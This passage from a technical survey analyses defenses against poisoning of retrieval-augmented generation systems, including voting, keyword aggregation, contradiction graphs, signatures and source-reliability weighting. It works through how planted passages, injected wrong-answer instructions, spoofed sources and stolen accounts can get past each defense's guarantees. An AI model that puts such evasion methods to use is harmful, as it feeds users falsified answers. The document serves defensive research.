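All of this concerns edits to documents that are already candidates. On MS MARCO, BM25 first selected 1,000 passages per query, and the smoothed model only re-ranked them. An attacker who plants a passage writes every word of it instead of editing an honest one, so $R$ equals $T$, $\Delta$ equals 1, and the bound excludes nothing.

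RAGPart's vote among document fragments has no certificate either, because the system returns several documents. Pathmanathan and colleagues note that returning only one document would restore the guarantee of the original voting scheme but could make the retriever much less useful.

### The case against a general insertion certificate

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of texts that an attacker may add, and $\tau_k(q)$ the score of the k-th best honest passage for the query $q$. A guarantee that no planted passage can enter the top-k requires

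$$\max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \mathrm{sim}(q,t) < \tau_k(q)$$

If the attacker may add any text, $\mathcal{T}$ contains the query itself. When a retriever embeds queries and passages the same way and ranks by cosine similarity, a copy of the query scores 1. No legitimate passage can score higher, so the condition fails for every query.

Some retrievers encode queries and passages differently, so a passage that copies the query may have a similarity score below 1. It still enters the top-k if it scores higher than the k-th legitimate passage, as it always did in Zou and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions. A copy that does so disproves a claim that no injected passage can enter the top-k, although a passage containing only the question rarely changes the answer.

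A better scorer might give bare questions a low score, but the attacker could then copy the best honest passage and change one fact. To exclude the copy while keeping the original, the scorer would have to give very different scores to nearly identical texts, which RobustMask's smoothing prevents. Changing $R$ words can raise or lower a smoothed score by at most $\Delta$, so the limit that stops a low-ranked document from climbing through small edits also lets a falsified copy of the best document keep most of its score. Suppose the top document in the 50-word example scores 0.95. A copy with two words changed, enough to alter a dose or a date, scores at least 0.76, so it is certain to outrank the tenth document, at 0.70.

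An insertion certificate is possible only if the system restricts what people can add or who can add it. One restriction is to reject text that contains a near-copy of the query. *CamoDocs* finds that this does little harm to accuracy when there is no attack, because legitimate documents seldom repeat a user's exact wording. Accuracy hardly changed on HotpotQA and Natural Questions and fell by about 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points on MS MARCO. But the rule permits paraphrases and falsified copies of legitimate passages. A certificate requires a limit on the score of every text the rule allows, and there are far too many such texts to check.

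Certification is easier when outsiders can only fill in a fixed form. If they can only choose a product from a menu and give it one to five stars, the operator can embed every possible entry and compare the highest score with $\tau_k(q)$. For free text, the operator can instead allow only approved staff to add documents. This prevents outsiders from inserting text directly, but a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account still can.

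A limit on how many top-k places one author can fill also limits the number of planted passages in the top k, and answer certificates depend on that number. This is weaker than a guarantee that keeps planted passages out entirely.

### A vote among passages

The simplest answer certificate comes from a vote. Suppose a system retrieves nine passages and asks the model the same question nine times, each time with a different passage. Seven responses name Canberra as the capital of Australia and two name Sydney.

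Each passage that an attacker switches from Canberra to Sydney moves one vote from the leader to the runner-up. Canberra still wins 5 to 4 after two switches, but loses 4 to 5 after three. The answer is therefore certified against two malicious passages but not three.

The content of those passages makes no difference, because each passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is. In ordinary RAG, the model reads all nine passages together, so one can discredit the rest. CorruptRAG's passages do this by describing the correct answer as outdated.

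Inserting new passages can do less damage than switching existing ones, because the new passages push out only the lowest-ranked ones. If the two Sydney passages ranked last, three planted passages would leave Canberra ahead 6 to 3 and four would leave it ahead 5 to 4, so the attacker would need five. If the lowest-ranked passages all supported Canberra, three would be enough, as with switching.

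### RobustRAG

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, extended this idea to free text with RobustRAG, a method they call "isolate-then-aggregate". The model responds to each passage separately, and the system then combines the responses in a way that limits the influence of each one. For multiple-choice questions, they use the vote. A simple vote works badly for open questions because it would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers.

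The keyword version works in four steps:

1. Ask the model to answer from each passage alone, or to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Extract the keywords from each response, counting each keyword once per response.
3. Keep the keywords that appear in enough responses.
4. Ask the model the question again, giving it only those keywords and none of the passages.

The certificate follows from how far an attacker can change the keyword counts. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, one of them planted, and keeps keywords that appear in at least two responses. In the responses to the other nine passages, "Everest" appears seven times, "Nepal" once and "Fuji" never. The system will keep "Everest" whatever the attacker does. It will drop "Fuji", because the planted passage can raise its count only to one. The attacker controls whether "Nepal" reaches two. That leaves two possible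 keyword lists, and the certificate holds if the model answers correctly from both.

An attacker who controls $c$ keywords can produce $2^c$ possible lists. When $c$ is above 15 (more than 32,768 lists), Xiang and colleagues stop and count the question as uncertified.

The second version, secure decoding, combines predictions while the model is writing. For each new token, the model computes a probability distribution from each passage separately, and the system adds the distributions. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the honest passages give "Everest" a total of 6.2 and the second-highest token 1.1, one planted passage can raise any other token to at most 2.1, so "Everest" still has the highest total.

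For longer texts, the system picks the leading token only if its lead exceeds a margin $\eta$. Otherwise it uses the token the model would write without any passages, which the attacker can't influence. If the honest lead exceeds $\eta$ plus the number of malicious passages, the system is certain to pick the leading token. In some closer cases the attacker can decide which of these two tokens appears, so the proof covers every text that can result from either one. If the attacker could force some other token, the proof fails.

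The table shows results for Mistral-7B with ten passages from Google Search and 100 questions from each collection. RealtimeQA contains questions about current events. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which every possible outcome is correct.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, one passage inserted | Certified, one passage altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Vote | 81% | 71% | 59% |
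| RealtimeQA, open | Keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, open | Decoding | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | Decoding | 62% | 29% | 13% |

Plain RAG answered 69% of the open RealtimeQA questions correctly but had a certified accuracy of zero, because one passage can control the whole response. The keyword version therefore added a guarantee for 38% of the questions without losing ordinary accuracy.

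An attack can fail even on a question without a certificate. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the keyword version with injected instructions and with false texts, it still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly in both cases. Together, the proof and the tests only show that accuracy under the worst possible attack on those questions is between 38% and 72%.

The certification procedure requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so researchers can run it on a benchmark, but an operator can't use it to check whether the answer to a live question is safe. A certified accuracy of 38% describes a collection of questions, and a user can't tell from it which answers are covered.

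Generating separate responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as plain RAG in Xiang and colleagues' tests with Mistral. It also prevents the model from combining facts from different passages. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, whose questions need information from two articles. With no attack, accuracy fell from 71–76% to 55–57%, depending on the language model. On MS MARCO, the change ranged from a loss of seven points to a gain of five.

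Putting several passages in each group recovers some of this ability but leaves fewer votes. With groups of three, decoding no longer reduced accuracy on RealtimeQA, but fewer questions had a certificate. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and running the method on each.

Pathmanathan and colleagues object that the method assumes each relevant passage can answer the question by itself and that the retriever will find many such passages. These assumptions are reasonable for well-known facts, which many pages repeat. But if a fact appears on only one page, the correct answer gets one vote, and a single planted passage can tie it.

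### What PRA-RAG's bound covers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) certifies something between a ranking and an answer. By default, its method retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It represents each combination by joining its three embeddings end to end, then finds the combination that needs the smallest radius around it to include more than half of all combinations. The language model receives a weighted average of that combination's three embeddings instead of the passages. For models that accept only text, another model first turns the average into words.

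The proof relies on overlapping majorities. Let $z$ be the combination chosen without an attack and $z'$ the one chosen with it. Suppose a radius $R$ around $z$ still takes in more than half of the combinations after the attack. The radius around $z'$ also takes in more than half and can't be larger than $R$, because the method looks for the smallest. Two majorities of the same set must share at least one member, so

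$$\text{angle}(z, z') \le 2R$$

Finding the best centre exactly is slow, so Tan and colleagues use an approximation and a looser bound of three times the estimated radius.

This limits how far the chosen embedding can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. The limit is also loose. With Mistral-7B and PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Across all the models and attacks, it ranged from 48 to 134 degrees, and two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0 are 90 degrees apart. A false document can differ from a true one by much less than the bound allows. The records that gave different potencies for the same cancer drug had cosine similarities above 0.97, so they were less than 14 degrees apart. Also, the theorem covers the joined embeddings, but the model receives a weighted average that the method computes from them.

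Tan and colleagues' bound on movement requires no assumptions about how honest and malicious embeddings are distributed, which is how they describe their guarantee. Their conclusion that the method selects honest passages, however, depends on an assumption added in the appendix: most honest combinations lie close together, and every combination with a planted passage lies outside that group. An attacker can break this assumption by writing a planted passage to resemble the honest ones.

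In tests with one planted passage among eight, PRA-RAG cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 46% to 1% with Mistral-7B. With no attack, PRA-RAG's accuracy was 60% on Natural Questions, compared with 61% for plain RAG, and 49% on HotpotQA, compared with 55%. These are good results against known attacks, but they are experimental and don't follow from the bound.

### When most of the passages are malicious

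All of these answer-stage guarantees assume that malicious passages make up a small part of what the system retrieves. PRA-RAG's requirement is stricter than it first appears, because it needs a majority of honest combinations as well as a majority of honest passages. With $K$ passages, $\varepsilon$ of them malicious, and combinations of $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

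If one of eight passages is malicious, 35 of the 56 combinations contain only benign passages. If two are malicious, only 20 combinations do, so the guarantee fails even though three quarters of the passages are benign. Tan and colleagues also report values of the bound for four malicious passages among 20, where 560 of the 1,140 combinations, just under half, contain only benign passages.

A theorem in *RAGSentinel* has a stronger conclusion, that the filter removes every planted passage. The method gives a second model the query and each passage in turn, and records how the passage shifts the model's internal state. It then subtracts the average shift and keeps the passages closest to the majority. Besides a majority of genuine passages, the theorem requires that genuine passages cause similar shifts and that planted ones cause clearly different shifts.

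The second requirement is very hard to meet. Subtracting the average makes the shifts of all ten passages sum to zero, so if one passage is planted, the average honest shift is only a tenth as long as the distance between it and the planted shift. The theorem requires that length to exceed 1.25 times the largest distance between any two honest passages. The planted passage must therefore be more than 12.5 times as far from the honest average as the two most different honest passages are from each other. The honest passages in ordinary search results are unlikely to be that close together. The filter did hold PoisonedRAG's success rate to between 3% and 11% with one planted passage, but the theorem probably doesn't explain why.

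Performance fell as the share of planted passages grew. When up to two of ten passages were planted, the attack succeeded less than 14% of the time. When four or more were, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one.

RobustRAG tolerates more malicious passages on easy questions. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was above 50% with three malicious passages among ten. On open RealtimeQA questions, it fell to zero with five. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method can do better from the passages alone once there are as many malicious passages as useful benign ones, because even a careful human reader couldn't tell which group to believe. Benign passages that are irrelevant to the question don't count toward this balance.

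If an attacker's documents fill the top-k, as Pathak and Sharma's coordinated documents nearly always did, every vote comes from those documents, and the vote would return the attacker's answer by a wide margin.

Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of malicious passages realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all of the top-ranked websites. That argument depends on the search engine keeping most malicious sites out of the top results, and on the difficulty of getting many separate sites to rank well. It doesn't apply to a company index where one account can upload ten documents in a minute. Similarity scores don't limit the number of malicious passages there either, because ten different texts can all match the query.

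Retrieving more passages forces the attacker to write more of them when many honest pages answer the question. With hundreds of such pages, going from 10 passages to 50 could add many honest votes. If only three pages answer the question, the increase adds none, and the attacker still needs only a few documents.

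## Weighting passages by source and provenance

Answer certificates hold only when few of the top-k passages are planted, and a system can help keep that number low by considering who supplied each passage. Pathak and Sharma's limit on upload screening doesn't cover defenses that use this information.

Provenance is the record of which source a passage came from and how it entered the collection. A passage is authentic if it came from the recorded source and nobody has altered it since. A source is reliable if its statements are usually true.

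A digital signature can establish that a document is authentic. The publisher computes it from the document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the document and that it hasn't changed. A signed document can still be false. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) considers an insider with a valid key who changes the standard deduction for a single person in a US tax document from 15,000 dollars to 15,500 and signs the new version. The signature check accepts it. Against a defense that checks signatures but ignores content, such an insider succeeds as often as against no defense.

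### Checking signed documents against each other

RAGShield rejects unsigned documents at upload, which keeps out anyone without a key. To catch insiders, it extracts dollar amounts and percentages from each document, identifies what each one refers to, and compares it with the values given for the same quantity elsewhere in the collection. Embeddings are little help here, since a passage altered to include a false deduction still has a cosine similarity of 0.9997 to the original.

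Patil made 430 attacks by altering figures in passages from five IRS publications. RAGShield caught all of them, while an embedding-based check missed 81.6%. The test suited RAGShield because every altered figure also appeared unaltered in at least one other passage. The method works only if most of the sources for a figure are uncompromised. Since all five publications came from one agency, an insider who could edit several of them could also change the figures used for comparison.

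Attackers who knew how RAGShield worked got past it about 31% of the time, always by writing numbers in forms it didn't recognise, such as "15.5K". Patil found no false alarms on 100 Wikipedia passages, but none of the passages contained the kind of figures RAGShield checks. Genuine updates are harder to handle, because next year's deduction will contradict every older document. RAGShield handles this with a calendar of when agencies normally change their figures, but an attacker could time a false change to match.

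### A penalty for unreliable sources

Search engines have long used trust in sources to resist spam. TrustRank, a method from 2004, starts with a small set of web pages that people have checked and spreads trust from them along links. Pages far from the trusted set rank much lower, according to Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) in *ReliabilityRAG*.

Many document collections have no links, but an operator can still give each source a reliability score $r$ between 0 and 1 and add it to the ranking:

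$$\text{score} = \cos(q,d) + \lambda \log r$$

The logarithm is zero for a perfectly reliable source and increasingly negative for less reliable ones. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

Suppose a planted passage has a cosine of 0.97 and comes from a source with a reliability of 0.1, while an honest passage has a cosine of 0.82 and a source reliability of 0.9. The planted passage's cosine is higher by 0.15, but the logarithm of its reliability is lower by log 9, or about 2.20. The honest passage therefore ranks higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.15/2.20 ≈ 0.068.

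A cosine can't exceed 1, so the attacker can gain at most another 0.03 by improving the text. If $\lambda$ is above 0.18/2.20 ≈ 0.082, no passage from that source can outrank the honest one, whatever its wording. In general, for an honest passage with cosine $c$ and reliability $r_h$, and an attacker's source with a lower reliability $r_a$, the condition is

$$\lambda > \frac{1-c}{\log(r_h/r_a)}$$

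To keep the source out of the top ten completely, ten honest passages must meet this condition. If the tenth has a cosine of 0.65 and a reliability of 0.9, $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.16. This is a kind of insertion certificate, but it depends on the system identifying the source correctly and giving it a low enough score.

Dot-product scores have no such limit. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's example about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the highest-scoring legitimate passage scored 1.97 and the planted one 4.29. With the same reliabilities, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1.06 to reverse their order, and a planted passage with a longer vector could require an even higher value. Scaling all vectors to length one restores the limit.

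This protection also lowers the ranking of new sources that are honest. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and every new source starts with a reliability of 0.1. A small clinic's first report of a drug side effect, with a cosine of 0.95, would rank below an established page with a cosine of 0.74. Starting new sources at 0.5 would reduce their disadvantage from 0.22 to 0.06, but it would help a new attacker just as much. Excluding the attacker's passages in the first example would then require a $\lambda$ of about 0.31. The system can't favor the clinic over the attacker until it has other evidence about them.

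### Where the reliability scores come from

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each passage's cosine similarity by a hand-set weight for its type of source: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated text, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. They tested this with ten queries and 120 health documents, ten of which were planted and correctly labelled as user-generated or AI-generated.

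Even with correct labels, planted documents took 14 of the 50 top-five places, down from 16. Their number fell on four queries and rose on two. One likely reason for the small drop is that a reliable source helps only if it covers the subject. A peer-reviewed paper with a cosine of 0.2 scores 0.19, while a planted user post with a cosine of 0.7 scores 0.28. Honest pages of unknown origin also get a lower weight than user posts, including planted ones.

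The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but this is weak evidence of better security. The share reached 100% on at least one query, yet in the attack test, every query had a planted document in its top five. So the relevance figures either come from a run without planted documents or count some planted documents as relevant. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also point out that an attacker who can give a document a false source label avoids the penalty.

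According to Shen and colleagues, RA-RAG (2025) estimates each source's reliability in advance instead of setting it by hand, then takes a vote in which answers from more reliable sources count for more. They add that nobody has shown it to withstand deliberate attacks.

Some systems favor well-supported information without scoring sources. GraphRAG turns a collection into a network of entities and the relations between them, and it prioritizes relations whose entities have many connections. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this weakened the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeded 57.6% of the time against GraphRAG on one dataset, compared with 88.4% against ordinary RAG. The paper also introduced an attack that plants a false relation along with text that gives it more connections, which succeeded up to 98% of the time. An attacker who can add text can inflate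 any measure of trust that the system computes from the text alone. TrustRank is harder to manipulate this way because its trust starts from pages that people have checked.

### ReliabilityRAG

Shen and colleagues treat the order of search results as a measure of reliability. They argue that search engines have spent two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results, so an attacker should find the lower places easier to reach. Their method shares its first step with RobustRAG:

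1. Ask the model to answer the question from each passage alone, and drop any passage for which it replies "I don't know".
2. Compare every pair of answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether two statements contradict each other.
3. Build a contradiction graph, with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict.
4. Find the largest set of passages with no lines between them. If several sets tie, choose the one with the higher-ranked passages.
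5. Give the model the question again with the full text of the passages in that set.

Suppose five passages, in ranked order, give the capital of Australia as Canberra, Canberra, Sydney, Canberra and Sydney. The largest consistent set contains the first, second and fourth, so the model reads only those. If four passages instead give Sydney, Canberra, Sydney and Canberra, two sets tie, and the method picks the Sydney pair because it includes the top-ranked passage. This version uses rank only to break ties.

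Because ReliabilityRAG passes on whole passages instead of keywords, it handles longer answers better than RobustRAG. In a biography-writing task with Llama 3.2 3B and no attack, a GPT-4o judge scored ReliabilityRAG 73 out of 100 and RobustRAG 56.

If the NLI model makes no mistakes, all honest answers agree, and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the method removes every planted passage. The honest passages form one consistent set, and no consistent set can contain both honest and planted passages.

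Theorem 1 allows for mistakes but requires a smaller share of planted passages. Let $k$ be the number of passages, of which at most one fifth are planted, and $m$ the number of honest ones. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the largest probability that the NLI model sees a contradiction between two honest answers, and $\varepsilon_2$ the largest probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a planted one. The theorem requires

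$$\varepsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \varepsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

for constants $\mu$ between 0 and ½ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The probability that the chosen set contains a planted passage then shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

With two planted passages among ten and $\mu = 0.25$, the NLI model may wrongly label honest answers as contradictory at most 3% of the time and miss a real contradiction at most 23% of the time. With ten planted among 50, the limit on false contradictions falls to 0.6%. The model Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests use other kinds of text, but they suggest the limits are hard to meet.

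The theorem also guarantees little for short lists. For two planted passages among ten, the proof's bound allows a failure probability above 55%. The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors on different pairs are independent, but a planted passage written to fool the model would probably do so on many pairs at once.

Shen and colleagues simulated short lists of passages, with a 5% rate of false contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones. Planted passages seldom got into the chosen set until there were more than about three among 10, or seven among 20. The simulations treated the errors as independent.

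### Sampling from longer lists

Finding the largest consistent set takes too long for lists of hundreds of passages. For these, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples, has the model answer from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of samples. It draws reliable passages more often. In the main tests, Shen and colleagues used 50 passages and 20 samples of two, and each passage's weight was 0.9 times that of the one above it:

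$$w_i = \frac{0.9^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} 0.9^{\,j-1}}$$

The first passage gets about 10% of the weight and the last about 0.06%. Out of 20 samples, the first appears in about 3.8 on average, the 25th in 0.3 and the last in 0.02. A planted passage in last place usually does no harm because the model never reads it, but a useful honest passage in that position usually goes unread too.

The table shows accuracy on 100 questions about current events when one passage contains an injected instruction to give a wrong answer.

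| Model | Method | No attack | Passage 1 attacked | Passage 25 attacked | Passage 50 attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain RAG | 67% | 41% | 20% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 51% | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG, sampling | 72% | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Plain RAG | 71% | 44% | 66% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG, keywords | 66% | 63% | 61% | 63% |
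| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG, sampling | 77% | 69% | 79% | 77% |

ReliabilityRAG was the most accurate of these methods in every column, but it was most vulnerable when the first passage was attacked. With Mistral, it gave the attacker's answer about 22% of the time when the attack was in the first passage and 1% when it was in the last. RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer less often than ReliabilityRAG when the first passage was attacked.

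The first passage does so much damage partly because few of the others are useful. Only 19% to 31% of the passages retrieved for a question contained the correct answer, depending on the dataset. In repeated runs with Mistral, a planted passage in first place was in the chosen set for 61% of questions.

Shen and colleagues also tried an attack designed for this defense. It instructed the model to answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false, because the NLI model rarely detects a contradiction between "A or B" and "A". The planted passage got into the chosen set more often (72% of questions), but accuracy didn't fall, since the model often answered "A". A better attack might get around the contradiction check without weakening the false claim.

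### When similarity decides the rank

If the ranking comes from embedding similarity, ReliabilityRAG gives the most weight to the passages that an attacker has optimised most successfully. Suppose five of 50 passages are planted. With equal weights, about 19% of two-passage samples would include at least one planted passage. The decaying weights reduce that share to 0.7% if the planted passages are in the last five places, but raise it to 65% if they are in the first five.

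The experiments don't show which case is more realistic. Shen and colleagues chose the position of the planted passage, so its rank didn't depend on retrieval. When they attacked several passages at once, they always chose the lowest-ranked ones. With four of ten passages attacked, accuracy was about 52%, compared with 26% for RobustRAG.

Their ranking also measured relevance more than reliability. The researchers took search results from Google, then reordered the short extracts with a reranker that scores text for relevance to the query. Google's judgement of the sites therefore affected which pages were in the list, but not their final order. A planted passage that opens with the user's question would probably rank well under such a system.

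ReliabilityRAG can use other weights, such as citation counts or ratings of each source. These weights would avoid the problem as long as the attacker can't change them by editing the passage.

### A re-test with more planted passages

In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym tested a contradiction filter based on ReliabilityRAG. Across their four collections, it missed 79% to 100% of the planted passages and removed 19% to 53% of the legitimate ones. On Natural Questions, five of the ten passages were planted, far above the one-fifth limit in Theorem 1. Five planted passages that agree can form the largest consistent set, in which case the filter keeps them and deletes legitimate passages that contradict them.

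Even the original method would have trouble with a list like that. If the five honest passages also agreed, the two groups would tie and the method would pick the higher-ranked one. That would usually be the planted group, because its passages opened with the user's question.

The re-test is weaker evidence about how well ReliabilityRAG works when planted passages are rare. Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version with a smaller NLI model, and it appears to have compared the passages instead of the short answers a language model draws from them. Two long passages can support different answers without any sentence in one clearly contradicting the other, so some of the misses may be due to the simpler version. The results still show what can happen when planted passages are numerous.

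### False identities

Source weighting assumes that one attacker can't pose as many sources. Suppose a system weights votes by reliability, giving an established source a weight of 0.9 and each new account 0.1. Ten new accounts that give the same false answer have a combined weight of 1.0 and outvote the established source.

The penalty in the ranking rule is harder to defeat by adding accounts, because each passage has to overcome it separately. Ten accounts with a reliability of 0.1 can't push any passage above the limit for that reliability. But they can still fill any places in the ranking that no better passage takes, and they can try to earn higher reliability scores by publishing honest material first.

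Kumar and Sahaym assume that the system that issues accounts prevents false identities, and they didn't test what happens when it fails. This is reasonable in a company that ties each account to an employee, but much less so on a website where anyone can register.

An attacker may not need a new identity if a trusted site accepts public posts, because a system that scores whole websites gives a planted post the site's reputation. In a test of live AI search by Liu, Hong and colleagues, planted articles did better on sites that the services already cited often, which suggests the same risk.

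### Trusted sources that turn bad

Passages planted through a stolen account or by a dishonest insider get the full benefit of the source's good reputation. Suppose a planted passage from a compromised source has a cosine of 0.90 and a reliability of 0.9, and an honest passage has a cosine of 0.92 and a reliability of 0.7. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the planted passage scores 0.889 and the honest one 0.884, so source weighting puts the planted passage first when cosine alone would have ranked them correctly.

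A system can lower a source's score when people discover planted documents, but this takes time. Kumar and Sahaym analysed a rule that estimates the share of each source's documents that are malicious and updates the estimate whenever someone checks one. They assumed that an unknown source starts with an estimate of 34.3%. People could then expose 19 planted documents in a row from a source with a long clean record before its estimate rose to that level. If unknown sources started at 5%, the estimate would reach that level after three exposed documents. The attacker could plant more documents than these counts suggest, because people check only some of them.

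An attacker can also mix planted documents with honest ones. The rule forgets good evidence four times as fast as bad, so if a share $p$ of a source's checked documents are malicious, the estimate settles at

$$\frac{4p}{1+3p}$$

With $p = 10\%$ the estimate is 31%, so the source still looks better than an unknown one. It loses that advantage when $p$ reaches 11.5%, or 1.3% if unknown sources start at 5%. Forgetting good evidence faster catches the attacker sooner, but it also harms honest sources. If reviewers wrongly judge 11.5% of an honest source's documents to be malicious, that source gets the same estimate as an attacker.

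These figures come from the mathematics of the rule and from simulation. In Kumar and Sahaym's main benchmark, a document's source always revealed whether the document was planted, so they do not use it to judge how well source scores detect attacks. Their system also limits how far a source's good record can lower suspicion of a new document, which restricts what an attacker can gain by building a reputation.

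Provenance is also useful after an attack, because an operator who learns that an account was stolen can find everything added through it. In an agent's memory, this works only if each summary or note includes a record of its source documents.

### A limit on passages per source

Capping the number of passages from each source limits the damage from an attack and doesn't require judging which sources are reliable. If the top-k may include at most $c$ passages per source, an attacker who controls $s$ sources can take at most $sc$ places. One account could fill all ten places without a cap, as in Pathak and Sharma's attack, but only two with a cap of two, which is exactly the one-fifth limit in Theorem 1. With a cap of one, two malicious sources would still be within that limit.

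None of these studies tested a cap, and the number of useful passages it would remove depends on the collection. An employee's question about parental leave might need five sections of the staff handbook, and a cap of two would remove three of them. The company could exempt the handbook if only a few people can edit it, but an attacker who stole one of their accounts could then fill the whole list.

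The operator also has to decide what counts as a source. A cap on each website would treat all of Reddit as one source, which would keep out many planted posts along with many useful ones. A cap on each Reddit account would let more honest posts through, but an attacker could get around it by opening more accounts.
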